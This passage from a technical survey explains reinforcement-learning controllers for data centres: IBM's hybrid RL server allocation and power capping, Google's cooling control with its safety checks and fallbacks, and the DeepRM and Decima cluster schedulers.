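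Unlike the method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, IBM's also had no limit on how far the new policy could depart from the recorded one. The arbiter could choose any allocation with a high estimated value, even if few records supported the estimate. How best to set such a limit is still an open question. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, replaced one long step with a chain of four shorter ones, each kept close to the policy before it. Over a middle range of total step lengths, the four-step chain averaged 79.9 on nine simulated robot tasks, against 41.9 for a single step. But in a separate test, keeping the later steps close to the first policy in the chain worked about as well on average as keeping each close to its predecessor. Choi, Cho and Hong also prove that an error of up to ε in the values can reduce the guaranteed improvement by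 up to 2ε, but the proof does not establish how large ε is in a trained network.

### Results against each starting policy

The 2006 experiments used two kinds of simulated traffic. In open-loop traffic, requests arrive at random at an average rate between 10 and 400 per second, however slow the site is. In closed-loop traffic, between 5 and 90 customers each wait for a page, pause for 0.17 seconds on average and then request another. A slow site therefore receives fewer requests under closed-loop traffic, which stops the queue from growing without limit.

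For open-loop traffic the starting policy was the queueing formula of 2005. Closed-loop traffic needed a different model, called Mean Value Analysis, which builds up its prediction one customer at a time. A customer who arrives at a server shared by *m* customers finds, on average, the queue that there would be with only *m* − 1. So

response time with *m* customers = service time × (1 + queue with *m* − 1)

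queue with *m* customers = *m* × response time ÷ (response time + pause)

The calculation starts from an empty queue and repeats these two lines until it reaches the actual number of customers per server. For 90 customers and Trade3's average service time of 8.3 milliseconds, it gives a response time of about 82 milliseconds with three servers, 39 with four and 25 with five. Under steady load, the predictions were within 25% of the measured averages.

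The researchers also ran deliberately worse controllers to find out how much the starting policy matters. The table shows how much total SLA payments per decision across all three applications rose when the trained networks replaced each controller.

| Traffic | Starting policy | Gain from hybrid RL |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Random allocation | 113% |
| Open-loop | Queueing formula without smoothing | 30.6% |
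| Open-loop | Queueing formula with smoothing | 10.0% |
| Closed-loop | Random allocation | 279% |
| Closed-loop | Mean Value Analysis without smoothing | 20.1% |
| Closed-loop | Open-loop formula, wrong for this traffic | 17.0% |
| Closed-loop | Mean Value Analysis with smoothing, values doubled | 12.7% |
| Closed-loop | Mean Value Analysis with smoothing | 11.9% |

The gains shrink as the starting policy improves, as theory predicts, because a better controller leaves less room for improvement. The network estimates future payments as well as the current one, while the queueing model estimates only the current one. To check whether this difference alone explained the gain, the researchers also tested a version with the model's estimates doubled, since with a discount factor of 0.5, a payment that stays the same forever is worth twice its face value. The networks still earned 12.7% more,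 so the gain did not come merely from counting future payments.

The researchers ran a paired t-test for each pair of controllers, which compares two sets of scores from matching conditions, here nearly identical patterns of demand. All the differences were significant at the 1% level, with p-values around one in a million or less for open-loop traffic and at most 0.004 for closed-loop traffic. These figures make it very unlikely that the networks were ahead by chance on that demand, but they don't account for chance in training. The researchers report one trained policy for each starting policy, whereas Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained ten times for each setting because networks with different random starts can end up with quite different policies.

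The percentages depend on where the payment scale puts zero. If the contracts had together paid a fixed 100 points more per interval, every allocation would have been the same, but a 10% gain, from 60 to 66, would have become a gain of less than 4%, from 160 to 166. The researchers put the figures for random allocation in brackets because they doubted that those percentages meant much. The closed-loop random policy scored −23.0, so a gain of 279% presumably means a rise of about 64 points, to roughly 41. The other percentages have the same problem to a lesser degree.

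### Where the extra money came from

After training on the decisions of the best open-loop model, the networks raised the batch job's throughput by 12.7% over that model's result, while the trading sites' average response time grew by 2.6%. The model gave each trading site an average of 2.27 of the eight servers, and the networks gave each 2.04. This left the batch job 3.92 servers instead of 3.46, a 13% increase that accounts for nearly all of its extra throughput.

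The queueing models had led to the trading sites getting too many servers because they valued servers indirectly. They predicted a response time and then looked up the payment for it, and they tended to exaggerate how much a change in servers would affect response time. For a site near the top of an S-shaped payment curve, this exaggeration matters far more when the site loses a server than when it gains one. On the 2005 curve, a site that responds in 19 milliseconds earns 97. If losing a server would raise the response time to 38 milliseconds, the payment would fall to 20. If the model instead predicts 48 milliseconds, for a payment of −66, the manager overstates the loss by 86 points. If an extra server would cut the response time to 18 milliseconds but the model predicts 14, the error makes almost no difference, because the payment is about 98 or 99 in either case.

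Because the sites were usually fast, the models' errors mostly overstated the risk of removing a server, so the sites kept servers that the batch job could have used. The networks learned payments directly from the log and did not have this bias. They gave up a little trading revenue for a larger gain from the batch job. An operator who values trading customers more than the contract implies would dislike this trade-off, and should put that preference in the contract.

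### Reluctance to switch

The networks' other advantage was that they moved servers less often. Tesauro and colleagues traced this to the input for the previous allocation, using networks trained on open-loop data with no switching delay. They held site B's demand at 400 requests per second and varied site A's. At some levels of demand, two allocations were stable, and the arbiter's choice between them depended on which was already in place.

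The invented values below show how this works at a single level of demand. Each allocation lists the servers for site A, site B and the batch job.

| Previous allocation | Value of (3,5,0) next | Value of (4,4,0) next |
|---|---|---|
| (3,5,0) | 60 | 57 |
| (4,4,0) | 56 | 62 |

If already in place, (4,4,0) is the better allocation, at 62 against 60 for (3,5,0). But moving to it from (3,5,0) gives only 57, because the move itself carries a penalty, so the arbiter stays where it is. It also stays at (4,4,0) if it is already there. In the real network, the arbiter kept (3,5,0) as site A's demand rose well past the point where (4,4,0) would have been better if already in place, and kept (4,4,0) as demand fell well below that point.

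Engineers call this kind of lag hysteresis, a term from physics for the dependence of a system's state on its history. The Kubernetes HPA gets a similar effect from its tolerance band and its five-minute wait before scaling down, but people chose those numbers, whereas the networks learned the lag from payments.

A lag helped in the prototype for several reasons, even with no imposed delay. A server newly assigned to Trade3 was slow at first, apparently because it had to start processes and create Java threads. Spreading the load over the new set of servers also took time. A rise in demand might also be so brief that the arbiter would have to move the server straight back. The queueing models did not include any of these effects.

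### The switching delay and the end of thrashing

To make these effects as clear as possible, the researchers added a switching delay of 4.5 seconds. A reassigned server stopped working for its old application at once but started working for the new one only after the delay, so it was idle for 90% of its first interval. The researchers collected new logs with this delay and trained new networks on them. The delay lowered revenue under every controller, but much more under the queueing models. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for the best queueing model first and for the networks trained on its log second.

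| Traffic | Switching delay | Average servers per trading site | Typical change in servers per interval | Gain in payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | None | 2.27 → 2.04 | 0.578 → 0.464 | 10.0% |
| Open-loop | 4.5 seconds | 2.31 → 1.86 | 0.581 → 0.269 | 16.4% |
| Closed-loop | None | 2.38 → 2.24 | 0.654 → 0.486 | 11.9% |
| Closed-loop | 4.5 seconds | 2.36 → 1.95 | 0.736 → 0.331 | 27.9% |

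The typical change is a root-mean-square figure, which gives large moves extra weight. Without a delay, the networks reduced it by 20% for open-loop traffic and 26% for closed-loop traffic. With the delay, they reduced it by 54% and 55%. The queueing models moved servers about as much as before, or more, because their formulas included no penalty for moving a server.

The largest gain, 27.9%, arose because the closed-loop model's estimates made the arbiter move servers back and forth under very heavy load. The model estimated that site A needed seven servers to earn well, while its estimate for site B switched between one and two. When the estimate for B was one, the arbiter chose (7,1,0) for A, B and the batch job. When it was two, only six servers were left for A, which the model estimated was too few. The arbiter therefore cut A to its guaranteed minimum and gave the rest to the batch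 job, for a split of (1,2,5). A few seconds later, the estimate for B fell back to one and the arbiter reversed the move.

Each of these reversals transferred six of the eight servers. Because of the delay, those six sat idle for 4.5 of the next five seconds, wasting about two-thirds of the cluster's capacity. Engineers call this thrashing. A difference of one server in one estimate caused it, and the arbiter acted correctly on the values it received.

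The networks trained on this log kept a site at a steady five servers during a heavy spike in demand, and this kind of thrashing disappeared. The old controller's worst fault was jumping suddenly to seven servers, but the log recorded the reward from many such jumps, so the networks could learn to avoid them. A more cautious model would have produced a log with few such examples.

The 27.9% gain was measured against a model that assumed servers move instantly, in a system where a moved server lost 90% of its first interval. The researchers noted that more sophisticated models could have taken dynamic effects into account. A hand-written rule, such as a penalty for each server moved or a limit on moves per interval, would also have been easy to add. They tested neither. The gains without a delay, 10.0% and 11.9%, are a fairer guide to what learning added to a reasonable model, although some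 of that advantage came from reducing the losses from moving servers, which a simple rule could also have done.

### Limits of the evidence

The test used only three applications on eight servers, with simulated demand. The patterns of demand were nearly identical from run to run, which makes the comparison between controllers fair, but the networks probably faced much the same demand in the test as in the log they had trained on. The experiments therefore didn't test workload shift, the change in demand or software that makes old records a poor guide. IBM's researchers built every baseline and didn't compare the hybrid with the live learner of 2005 on the new set-up. The training method, the form of the value function, its inputs and the size of the system had all changed since 2005, so the results don't show which change produced the improvement.

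Nat McAleese, who reviewed the paper in a Cambridge seminar, thought the real problem was the lack of a standard benchmark, and made the same complaint about several later papers on resource allocation. McAleese also called the network tiny and asked whether dividing the work between managers and an arbiter made sense when the values are learned, since IBM had originally justified the design by saying that people find it natural to write utility functions. That is a fair question about the separate learners. McAleese also objected that the arbiter has to solve a computationally intractable problem, but this does not hold for the prototype, because its servers are identical and the arbiter needs only the short calculation that IBM used from the start.

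Hybrid RL also weakens the main argument for learning from the 2005 experiments, which was that it saves the labour of building a model. Somebody now has to supply an acceptable first controller, and cannot discard it afterwards. Like the 2005 table, the networks need retraining after a change of SLA, and perhaps after a hardware upgrade. The researchers proposed falling back on the queueing model after such a change, to keep performance acceptable while the system recorded a new log for retraining. The patent application also lets the old controller keep control permanently in certain states.

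This arrangement is sensible, and Kephart and Chess had recommended keeping trusted components beside new ones, but the researchers did not test it. They also did not describe how the system would detect a change. An administrator who rewrites the SLA knows about it, but a gradual change in customer behaviour might go unnoticed until payments fell.

The argument that learning saves labour still holds in part, because the results for poor starting policies suggest that the first controller need not be very good. The open-loop formula was wrong for closed-loop traffic, yet the networks trained on its log earned 17.0% more than the formula did. An operator could therefore write a crude model or a few rules and let the learner improve on them, provided that customers can tolerate the crude version while the training data is collected.

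### What became of the method

Tesauro and colleagues thought hybrid RL would suit many tasks besides server allocation, including sharing memory, bandwidth and processor time, and tuning databases. They looked for tasks with a manageable number of measurements, frequent decisions, rewards that arrive soon after the decision, and an existing controller that already performs acceptably. A task with rare decisions or rewards that take days to arrive would need a very long log.

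The journal version, *On the use of hybrid reinforcement learning for autonomic resource allocation* (Tesauro, Jong and colleagues, 2007), makes the same claims as the 2006 paper and repeats its abstract almost word for word. Its longer reference list includes research on robots that learn from demonstrations, other ways of learning values from recorded data, and PowerExecutive, IBM's software for managing the power consumption of servers.

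In 2006 the researchers were discussing possible commercial use with colleagues working on WebSphere XD and Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator, the two products that received Unity's value curves. In his 2011 account of the commercial version, Kephart describes no learner and lists learning among the key technologies the approach needed. There is no public sign that hybrid RL reached either product, or that anyone outside IBM has rerun the experiments.

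Later research on self-managing software took up the idea of training offline first. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) groups IBM's method with another that prepares a neural network offline to shorten learning on the live system. It notes that neither deals with changes to the managed software, such as an update that adds new options for the controller. A network with an input for the number of servers cannot estimate the value of a different kind of option, and the old log contains no examples of it.

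IBM's group then turned to power consumption. In *Managing Power Consumption and Performance of Computing Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2007) applied reinforcement learning to a laboratory cluster of blade servers, where the controller had to manage both power and response time.

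## Power and cooling: IBM's processor-speed controller and Google's cooling plants

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so an operator pays both to power the server and to cool it. IBM's researchers tried to cut the power bill by slowing processors, while Google's tried to cut the cooling bill by adjusting fans, pumps and chillers. In both cases the controller picks a setting, such as a power limit or a water temperature, and a bad choice can overheat equipment as well as delay customers.

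### IBM's power cap

In the 2007 experiment by Tesauro and colleagues, IBM's WebSphere XD package directed web requests to a chassis of blade servers, thin machines that share one enclosure, and limited how many requests each blade handled at once. The learned controller set only a power cap, in watts, for each blade. A fixed control loop in the blade's firmware measured power consumption continuously and slowed the processor to keep it just under the cap.

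Between 1 and 50 simulated customers requested pages, and the reward joined performance and power in one number:

reward = performance score − 0.01 × watts

The performance score is 1 while the average response time is under the one-second target, then falls steadily to 0 at two seconds. One watt is worth 0.01, the same as 10 milliseconds of delay beyond the target. A blade used between 75 and 120 watts, so even the largest possible saving would offset only 450 milliseconds of delay. Responses faster than one second don't raise the score, so a good controller lets response times rise to the target to save power.

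The researchers wrote two policies for comparison. The unmanaged policy left the power cap at 120 watts, which kept the processor at full speed. For the hand-crafted policy, they measured response time and power at ten caps and at customer numbers from 50 down to 0 in steps of 5. By their timings, this took about 16 hours. They then interpolated between the measurements and chose the cap with the highest reward for each number of customers.

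The learner used hybrid RL, the 2006 method of training offline on another controller's log. That log would normally come from the best available controller, but the researchers used a crude one to test whether the method could work without expert help. At each decision, the crude controller raised the cap by one watt with probability *r* ÷ (1 + *r*) and otherwise lowered it by one watt, where *r* is the response time divided by the one-second target. The cap was therefore equally likely to rise or fall at a response time of one second, and rose two times in three at two seconds. This random walk kept response times roughly near the target and provided plenty of exploration.

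### Repairs to the standard recipe

One neural network used only the number of customers and the cap. Another used the cap and 14 measurements of the system, and at first it did worse than the simpler one.

The cause was that the log had a reading every 5 seconds, but the cap could change only every 30 seconds. WebSphere XD assumed a constant processor speed, and more frequent changes disrupted it. Standard training treated every reading as a new decision, so the network learned to respond to slow periods with extreme caps, as if it could reverse them 5 seconds later, when on the real blade they stayed in force for 30 seconds.

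To avoid discarding the five-sixths of readings taken between decisions, the researchers split the log into six parts, with the readings from 0, 30 and 60 seconds in one, those from 5, 35 and 65 in another, and so on. They then joined the parts end to end, so that neighbouring records were 30 seconds apart. Most of these 30-second stretches included a change of cap partway through, so the researchers recorded the average cap as the decision. For example, if the cap was 100 watts for four readings and 101 for the next two, they recorded 100.3. That correction alone cut the training error by about 40%.

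The researchers also estimated the two parts of the reward, performance and power, separately and added the results, because the two depend on different things. A network predicted power barely better than assuming that a blade uses exactly its cap, so they used the cap as the estimate. For performance, they designed an output unit whose curve is flat and then slopes downwards, like the performance score.

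### What the power controller saved

The researchers ran each policy for six hours on a single blade with identical traffic. The 14-measurement network, trained on the rearranged log, earned the highest average reward and kept response times closest to the target. All the learned policies used less power than the hand-crafted one, but their responses were somewhat slower. The paper reports a saving of more than 10% of server power, presumably compared with a blade at full speed.

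The simpler network performed slightly worse than the hand-crafted policy. Both used only the number of customers, so this is the fairest comparison of learning with careful measurement. The learner's advantage came from using many measurements at once, which a hand-made grid could not do, because 14 measurements at five levels each make about six billion combinations. However, the repairs took expert knowledge of both the learning method and WebSphere XD, so this experiment gives only limited support to the claim that learning saves labour.

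The blades also ran cooler, which would reduce the cooling bill. For later work, the researchers projected savings near 20% with more realistic traffic, about 30% with multi-core processors and 50% or more from switching machines off.

### Google's cooling: advice, then control

In a large data centre, air handlers on the server floor cool the air with cold water. The warmed water goes to chillers, which are large refrigerators, and the heat leaves through cooling towers outside. Running the towers harder reduces the power the chillers need, and the best balance depends on the weather, the heat load and which machines are running.

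DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that recommended cooling actions to operators, who vetted them and carried them out. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but complained that the work took too much effort and supervision.

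*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling plant directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent its choice to the data centre. Kephart and Chess had expected this progression from suggestions to automatic low-level decisions.

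### A model learned in three hours

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) covers the fans and water valves of the air handlers on one Google server floor. Each handler had its own hand-tuned feedback controller. Because these controllers worked independently, some handlers could be nearly idle while others ran at full capacity.

The new controller used model-predictive control. A learned linear model predicted temperatures and air pressures from the previous two and a half minutes of readings. Every 30 seconds, the controller calculated the cheapest sequence of settings that would keep the readings near their targets, applied only the first step, and then replanned from new readings. The calculation limited each setting and its rate of change, so the controller could not choose a value outside the safe range.

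To train the model, the researchers varied the fans and valves at random for three hours, within a range taken from past operation. They also trained a second model on a week of records from the old controllers, which contained 56 times as much data. The second model produced a worse controller, with costs about 7% higher when temperatures and pressures were near their targets. The old controllers had held the air leaving each handler at a fixed offset from the temperature of the incoming water, so their records contained little about what other valve settings would do.

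### How an action is checked before it reaches the plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of the checks. It reports trials on the chiller plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Neither is a data centre, but the core algorithm resembles the one Google uses in its data centres. The existing rules came from Trane, a building-management company.

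Every five minutes the controller reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps.

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 fixed limits. Most are close to the current settings.
2. Ten neural networks, trained from different random starts, predict each combination's power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained readings will reach.
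3. The controller averages the ten predictions for each reading and adds their standard deviation as a safety margin. It discards any combination that would then break a limit.
4. From the rest it takes the combination with the lowest predicted power use, again with the standard deviation added. In 5% of decisions it explores, and favours combinations that look promising but uncertain.
5. The building's own management system runs separate safety checks and can change the settings before they reach the equipment.

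The invented figures below show the effect of the margins when the water must stay at or below 45 °F.

| Candidate | Highest water temperature | Power use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.1 + 0.4 = 44.5 °F | 400 + 10 = 410 kW | Chosen |
| B | 44.7 + 0.5 = 45.2 °F | 380 + 10 = 390 kW | Discarded |
| C | 44.0 + 0.3 = 44.3 °F | 395 + 30 = 425 kW | Allowed, but A has the lower total |

B would use the least power, but adding its margin puts it over the limit. C has a lower average prediction than A, but the networks disagree more about it. When exploring, the controller subtracts the margin from the predicted power use, which favours C.

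The margin protects only against errors on which the networks disagree. If the training records are misleading, all ten may give the same wrong answer. This nearly happened with the records from Trane's rules, which had kept many settings constant. The networks learned to ignore the settings and still predicted power use well. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They then chose the inputs more carefully and trained only on data from the learned controller's operation, although the rules had produced ten times as much. A single plant under fixed rules produces less varied data than the competing sites in IBM's 2006 log.

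Hand-written rules, rather than the learned controller, set the number of chillers running. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The limits were also hard to write. Facility managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but had never needed to list them all in advance. Some limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action, and the old rules sometimes broke the new limits. Most of the reported mistakes made the controller too cautious, but Kephart and Chess's worry about badly specified goals still applies.

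One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor used to enforce the 45 °F limit. The learned controller set that chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main supply to exactly 45 °F. This correction was useful, but if the main sensor were the one reading too low, the same behaviour would make the water warmer than the limit allows.

### How control returns to the older system

In the trials by Luo and colleagues, Trane's rules were both the starting point and the fallback controller. The learned controller's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting limits. Staff at either company could also switch it off when they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip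 the switch again before it could resume. The paper mentions such removals but gives no count.

Google's data centres have a similar arrangement, with eight published safety measures. Before an action takes effect, the program in the cloud discards options in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. Google monitors the learned controller for violations and keeps the cloud program in constant communication with the plant. After a violation, control moves automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to prevent sudden changes. Ordinary rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the program at any time. Gamble and Gao do not publish the limits or the number of these transfers, so outsiders cannot judge how often the measures were needed.

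### The savings and their baselines

| Trial | Baseline | Length | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recommendations (Evans and Gao) | Same site with recommendations off | One "typical day" published | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google's direct control (Gamble and Gao) | Performance before the learned controller | Nine months | 12% at launch, later about 30%, per unit of cooling |
| Google server floor (Lazic and colleagues) | A week under the old controllers | About one day per version | 6% or 9% of cost |
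| University campus (Luo and colleagues) | Trane's rules on alternate days | Three months | 9% of energy |
| Mixed-use building (Luo and colleagues) | Trane's rules on alternate days | Three months | 13% of energy |

The 40% figure applies only to cooling. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the energy used on top of what the computers need. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and total electricity use by 1.6%. The published graph shows PUE falling when the recommendations came on and rising when they went off, but it covers only one day, so it doesn't show whether the savings hold in other seasons.

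The 30% figure has a weaker baseline because it compares different periods. Weather, server load and maintenance may have changed in between. Performance improved as the training data grew, which fits, but does not prove, Google's explanation that the system learned from experience. Google had kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

With the same air-temperature targets as the old controllers, the new server-floor controller scored 18% better on the cost formula it was minimising but saved only 6% in money. The 9% figure came from a version that controlled aisle temperatures directly. The old controllers still scored better on the formula when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues say that a precise estimate of the savings needs longer trials.

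The trials by Luo and colleagues are the best designed. They alternated controllers daily, dropped the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, which made the baseline harder to beat. Much of the gain came from cooling the water more in the towers so that the chillers had less to do. Trane's rules balanced the work of towers and chillers only crudely. Savings were largest in cool weather and at light load, so a year-round figure might differ. The team had no time to test the parts of the system separately.

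Whether all these systems count as reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two building trials but not Google's data-centre cooling, because it finds no public primary source showing that the system was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues partly fill that gap by stating that their algorithm is similar to the data-centre one. Their method estimates the value of actions from recorded operation and then picks the best, much as IBM's hybrid did, but it retrains every day on its own decisions.

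### Digital twins and shadow running

By 2026 learned cooling control was in production outside Google. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and others that reports energy savings of 14–21% from offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre. The 2026 paper also notes that research on data-centre cooling has largely neglected classical gradient-based optimisation, a standard tool in engineering design. Learned controllers have therefore mostly been compared with fixed rules and simple feedback loops, though the planner of Lazic and colleagues comes close to gradient-based optimisation.

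Much of the newer work takes place in simulators, because trial and error on a live plant is slow and could overheat servers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) describes a workflow that trains prediction models on data from a small test facility, trains the controller against those models, and only then connects the controller to the facility. A digital twin extends this idea with a simulation of a particular plant that engineers keep up to date using the plant's sensor readings.

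In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from a digital twin of the liquid cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In a simulated plant with five server cabinets, their best controller kept servers in the desired temperature range 96% of the time, against 77% for rules based on an industry guideline, and cut cooling-tower power by 13%. When they applied learning only to the towers, however, tower power rose by 4%. A different learning algorithm in the same test cut power but kept the servers in range only 45% of the time.

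Their plan for reaching a real plant goes from the simulator to a physical testbed, then shadow running, then live control in phases. In shadow running, the learned controller receives live readings and calculates its actions, but the existing controller still runs the plant. Engineers can then look for dangerous or strange choices without risk. Shadow running is a poor test of energy savings, because the plant never carries out those choices and engineers cannot see how it would have responded. The trials by Luo and colleagues started in the same way, with recommendations that were ignored. LC-Opt has results only from the simulator stage.

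Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, propose using a digital twin to check every live action. Several trained policies each suggest an action, the twin simulates the results, and the system replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The system then selects the best action, which an engineer may approve, change or reject in favour of a conservative strategy. The proposal responds to falling trust in AI among data-centre operators. In industry surveys that the paper cites, the share confident in AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

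The paper's headline saving of 4.09% comes from running the learned controllers on a simulated twin of a real data centre, not on the plant itself. The twin's predictions of total cooling-plant power were off by 1.86% on average, nearly half the size of the saving. Some of that error would affect the learned controller and the rules equally and cancel out, but measuring how much would require a trial on the plant.

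## DeepRM and Decima: schedulers trained in simulators

Engineers built cooling simulators to keep partly trained controllers away from real equipment. Researchers had already used simulators to train schedulers, which decide which waiting jobs run next and how much of a cluster each one gets. The two best-known systems, DeepRM (2016) and Decima (2019), came from Hongzi Mao and collaborators at MIT and elsewhere. Both are now dated, but much later research builds on them or reacts to them.

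IBM's networks estimated the value of allocating each possible number of servers, and an arbiter compared the estimates. In DeepRM and Decima, a neural network takes in the state of the cluster and chooses the allocation directly, by outputting a probability for each possible action. This approach, deep reinforcement learning, needs neither a queueing model nor a separate arbiter, but someone still has to model the system to build the simulator used for training.

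### DeepRM: the cluster as a picture

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) treats a cluster as one pool of processor time and memory. Jobs arrive at random. When a job arrives, the scheduler knows how much of each resource the job needs and for how long, and it cannot interrupt a job once it has started.

The network receives this as a set of images. For each resource, a grid shows the next 20 time steps in one direction and units of the resource in the other, and the cells that running jobs will occupy are filled in. More grids show the ten jobs that have waited longest. A job that needs two units of processor capacity for three steps appears as a block two cells wide and three deep. A neural network needs a fixed number of inputs, so any other waiting jobs appear only as a count. The researchers also tried describing each job with a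 few numbers, but this worked less well, for reasons they did not fully understand.

In each step, the scheduler could start any combination of the ten visible jobs, which makes 1,024 choices. To avoid this, the network picks from 11 actions, either starting one of the ten jobs or doing nothing. After it starts a job, it receives updated images and picks again. The simulated clock advances only when it does nothing or picks a job that doesn't fit.

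### A three-job example of slowdown

DeepRM's main goal was a low average slowdown. A job's slowdown is the time from its arrival to its completion, divided by the time it needs to run, so 1 is the best possible score.

Suppose only one job fits on the cluster at a time. A ten-step job arrives at step 0, and two one-step jobs arrive at step 1.

| Job | Start the long job at once | Leave the cluster idle for one step |
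|---|---|---|
| Long job | Finishes at step 10, slowdown 1 | Finishes at step 13, slowdown 1.3 |
| First short job | Finishes at step 11, slowdown 10 | Finishes at step 2, slowdown 1 |
| Second short job | Finishes at step 12, slowdown 11 | Finishes at step 3, slowdown 2 |
| Mean slowdown | 7.3 | 1.4 |

The usual shortest-job-first rule would start the long job at step 0, because no other job is waiting. Delaying it is better here only because short jobs arrive soon afterwards. The scheduler has no advance information about these arrivals, so it has to learn how likely they are.

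The reward at each step is the sum of −1/*T* over all unfinished jobs, where *T* is a job's running time. The long job therefore adds −0.1 per step and each short job adds −1. A job that spends *C* steps in the system adds −*C*/*T* in total, where *C*/*T* is its slowdown. The rewards add up to −22 for the first schedule and −4.3 for the second.

### The policy-gradient update

DeepRM adjusts its policy directly instead of estimating values first. The simulator runs the same sequence of job arrivals 20 times. The runs differ because the network draws its actions at random from its own probabilities. For each decision, the training program adds up the rewards that followed (*v*) and subtracts the average for the same step across the 20 runs (*b*). It then changes the network's weights, θ:

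θ ← θ + α × Σ ∇log π(*s*, *a*) × (*v* − *b*)

π(*s*, *a*) is the probability the network gave to action *a* in state *s*, ∇log π(*s*, *a*) is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest, and α is the step size. If the 20 runs of the example averaged −15 from step 0, a run that waited and scored −4.3 would be 10.7 better than average, so the update would make waiting more likely. A run that started the long job and scored −22 would be 7 worse than average, so the update would make starting it less likely.

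DeepRM's training took 1,000 rounds and two million simulated runs of about 50 steps. Each round used 100 job arrival sequences and simulated each one 20 times. A round took 80 seconds on a 24-core server, so training took about 22 hours. A live system with five-second steps, like IBM's prototype, would have needed almost 16 years to produce as much experience.

### What DeepRM gained, and how

Mao and colleagues compared DeepRM with three rules on synthetic jobs, 80% of them short (one to three steps) and the rest long (10 to 15 steps). Packer favours the jobs that best fit the free resources, and Tetris* also favours short jobs. The table gives averages when arriving work was 130% of the cluster's capacity.

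| Scheduler | Slowdown | Completion time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, trained for slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM, trained for completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris* | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |
| Packer | 12.46 | 27.98 |

Each version of DeepRM performed best on the goal it was trained for. The version trained to minimise slowdown beat Tetris* by 39% on that measure but was 8% worse on completion time, so the operator's choice of goal matters a great deal.

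DeepRM's gain came from holding back long jobs, as in the three-job example. In 23.4% of steps at 110% load, it held back a job that would have fitted, and that job was almost always a long one. The three rules could not do this because they start any job that fits. A rule that reserved some capacity for short jobs might have captured part of the gain, but the researchers did not test one.

Each experiment lasted only 50 steps, which also helped DeepRM. When more work arrives than the cluster can do, some jobs have to wait, and delaying the long ones does little harm if new jobs soon stop arriving. In a cluster that runs continuously, the long jobs might wait indefinitely. DeepRM also did not model the boundaries between machines or dependencies between tasks.

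### Decima: jobs as graphs

Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018) dealt with more realistic jobs in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*. Their scheduler, Decima, schedules work for Spark, a system that processes large data sets on many machines. A Spark job is a graph of stages, such as reading two tables, filtering each and joining the results. A stage can start only after the stages it depends on have finished, and it consists of many tasks that can run in parallel. The tasks run on executors, processes that each hold a share of a machine's processors and memory.

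The order in which stages run affects how long a job takes. In one of the researchers' examples, a job takes about 28 seconds under a rule that starts with the branch containing the most work, and 20 seconds under a better plan, because the rule makes the final stage wait for the branch left until later. The number of executors also affects the running time. One test query on 100 GB of data sped up until it had 40 parallel tasks, while another gained little beyond 20.

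A graph neural network turns graphs of any size into inputs for these decisions. It starts from five measurements for each stage, including the number of tasks left and their average duration. It then works backwards from the end of the job, and computes a vector (a short list of numbers) for each stage:

*e*ᵥ = *g*( Σ *f*(*e*ᵤ) ) + *x*ᵥ

The sum runs over the stages *u* that directly depend on stage *v*, *x*ᵥ holds the stage's own measurements, and *f* and *g* are small neural networks. The vector can therefore describe all the work waiting for a stage. Suppose a stage needs 5 seconds, and the chains of work after it need 10 and 30 seconds. The longest chain from that stage takes 5 + 30 = 35 seconds, but a plain sum would give 45. The second network, *g*, allows Decima to learn a maximum instead. Further networks of the same kind summarise each job and then the whole cluster.

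Whenever a job arrives, or a stage finishes or runs out of tasks to start, Decima picks a stage to run and a limit on the total number of executors for that stage's job. To pick the stage, it scores each one that is ready to run, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to select one. If the job has 10 executors and the limit is 12, two more go to the chosen stage. Decima repeats this until there are no free executors or no ready stages.

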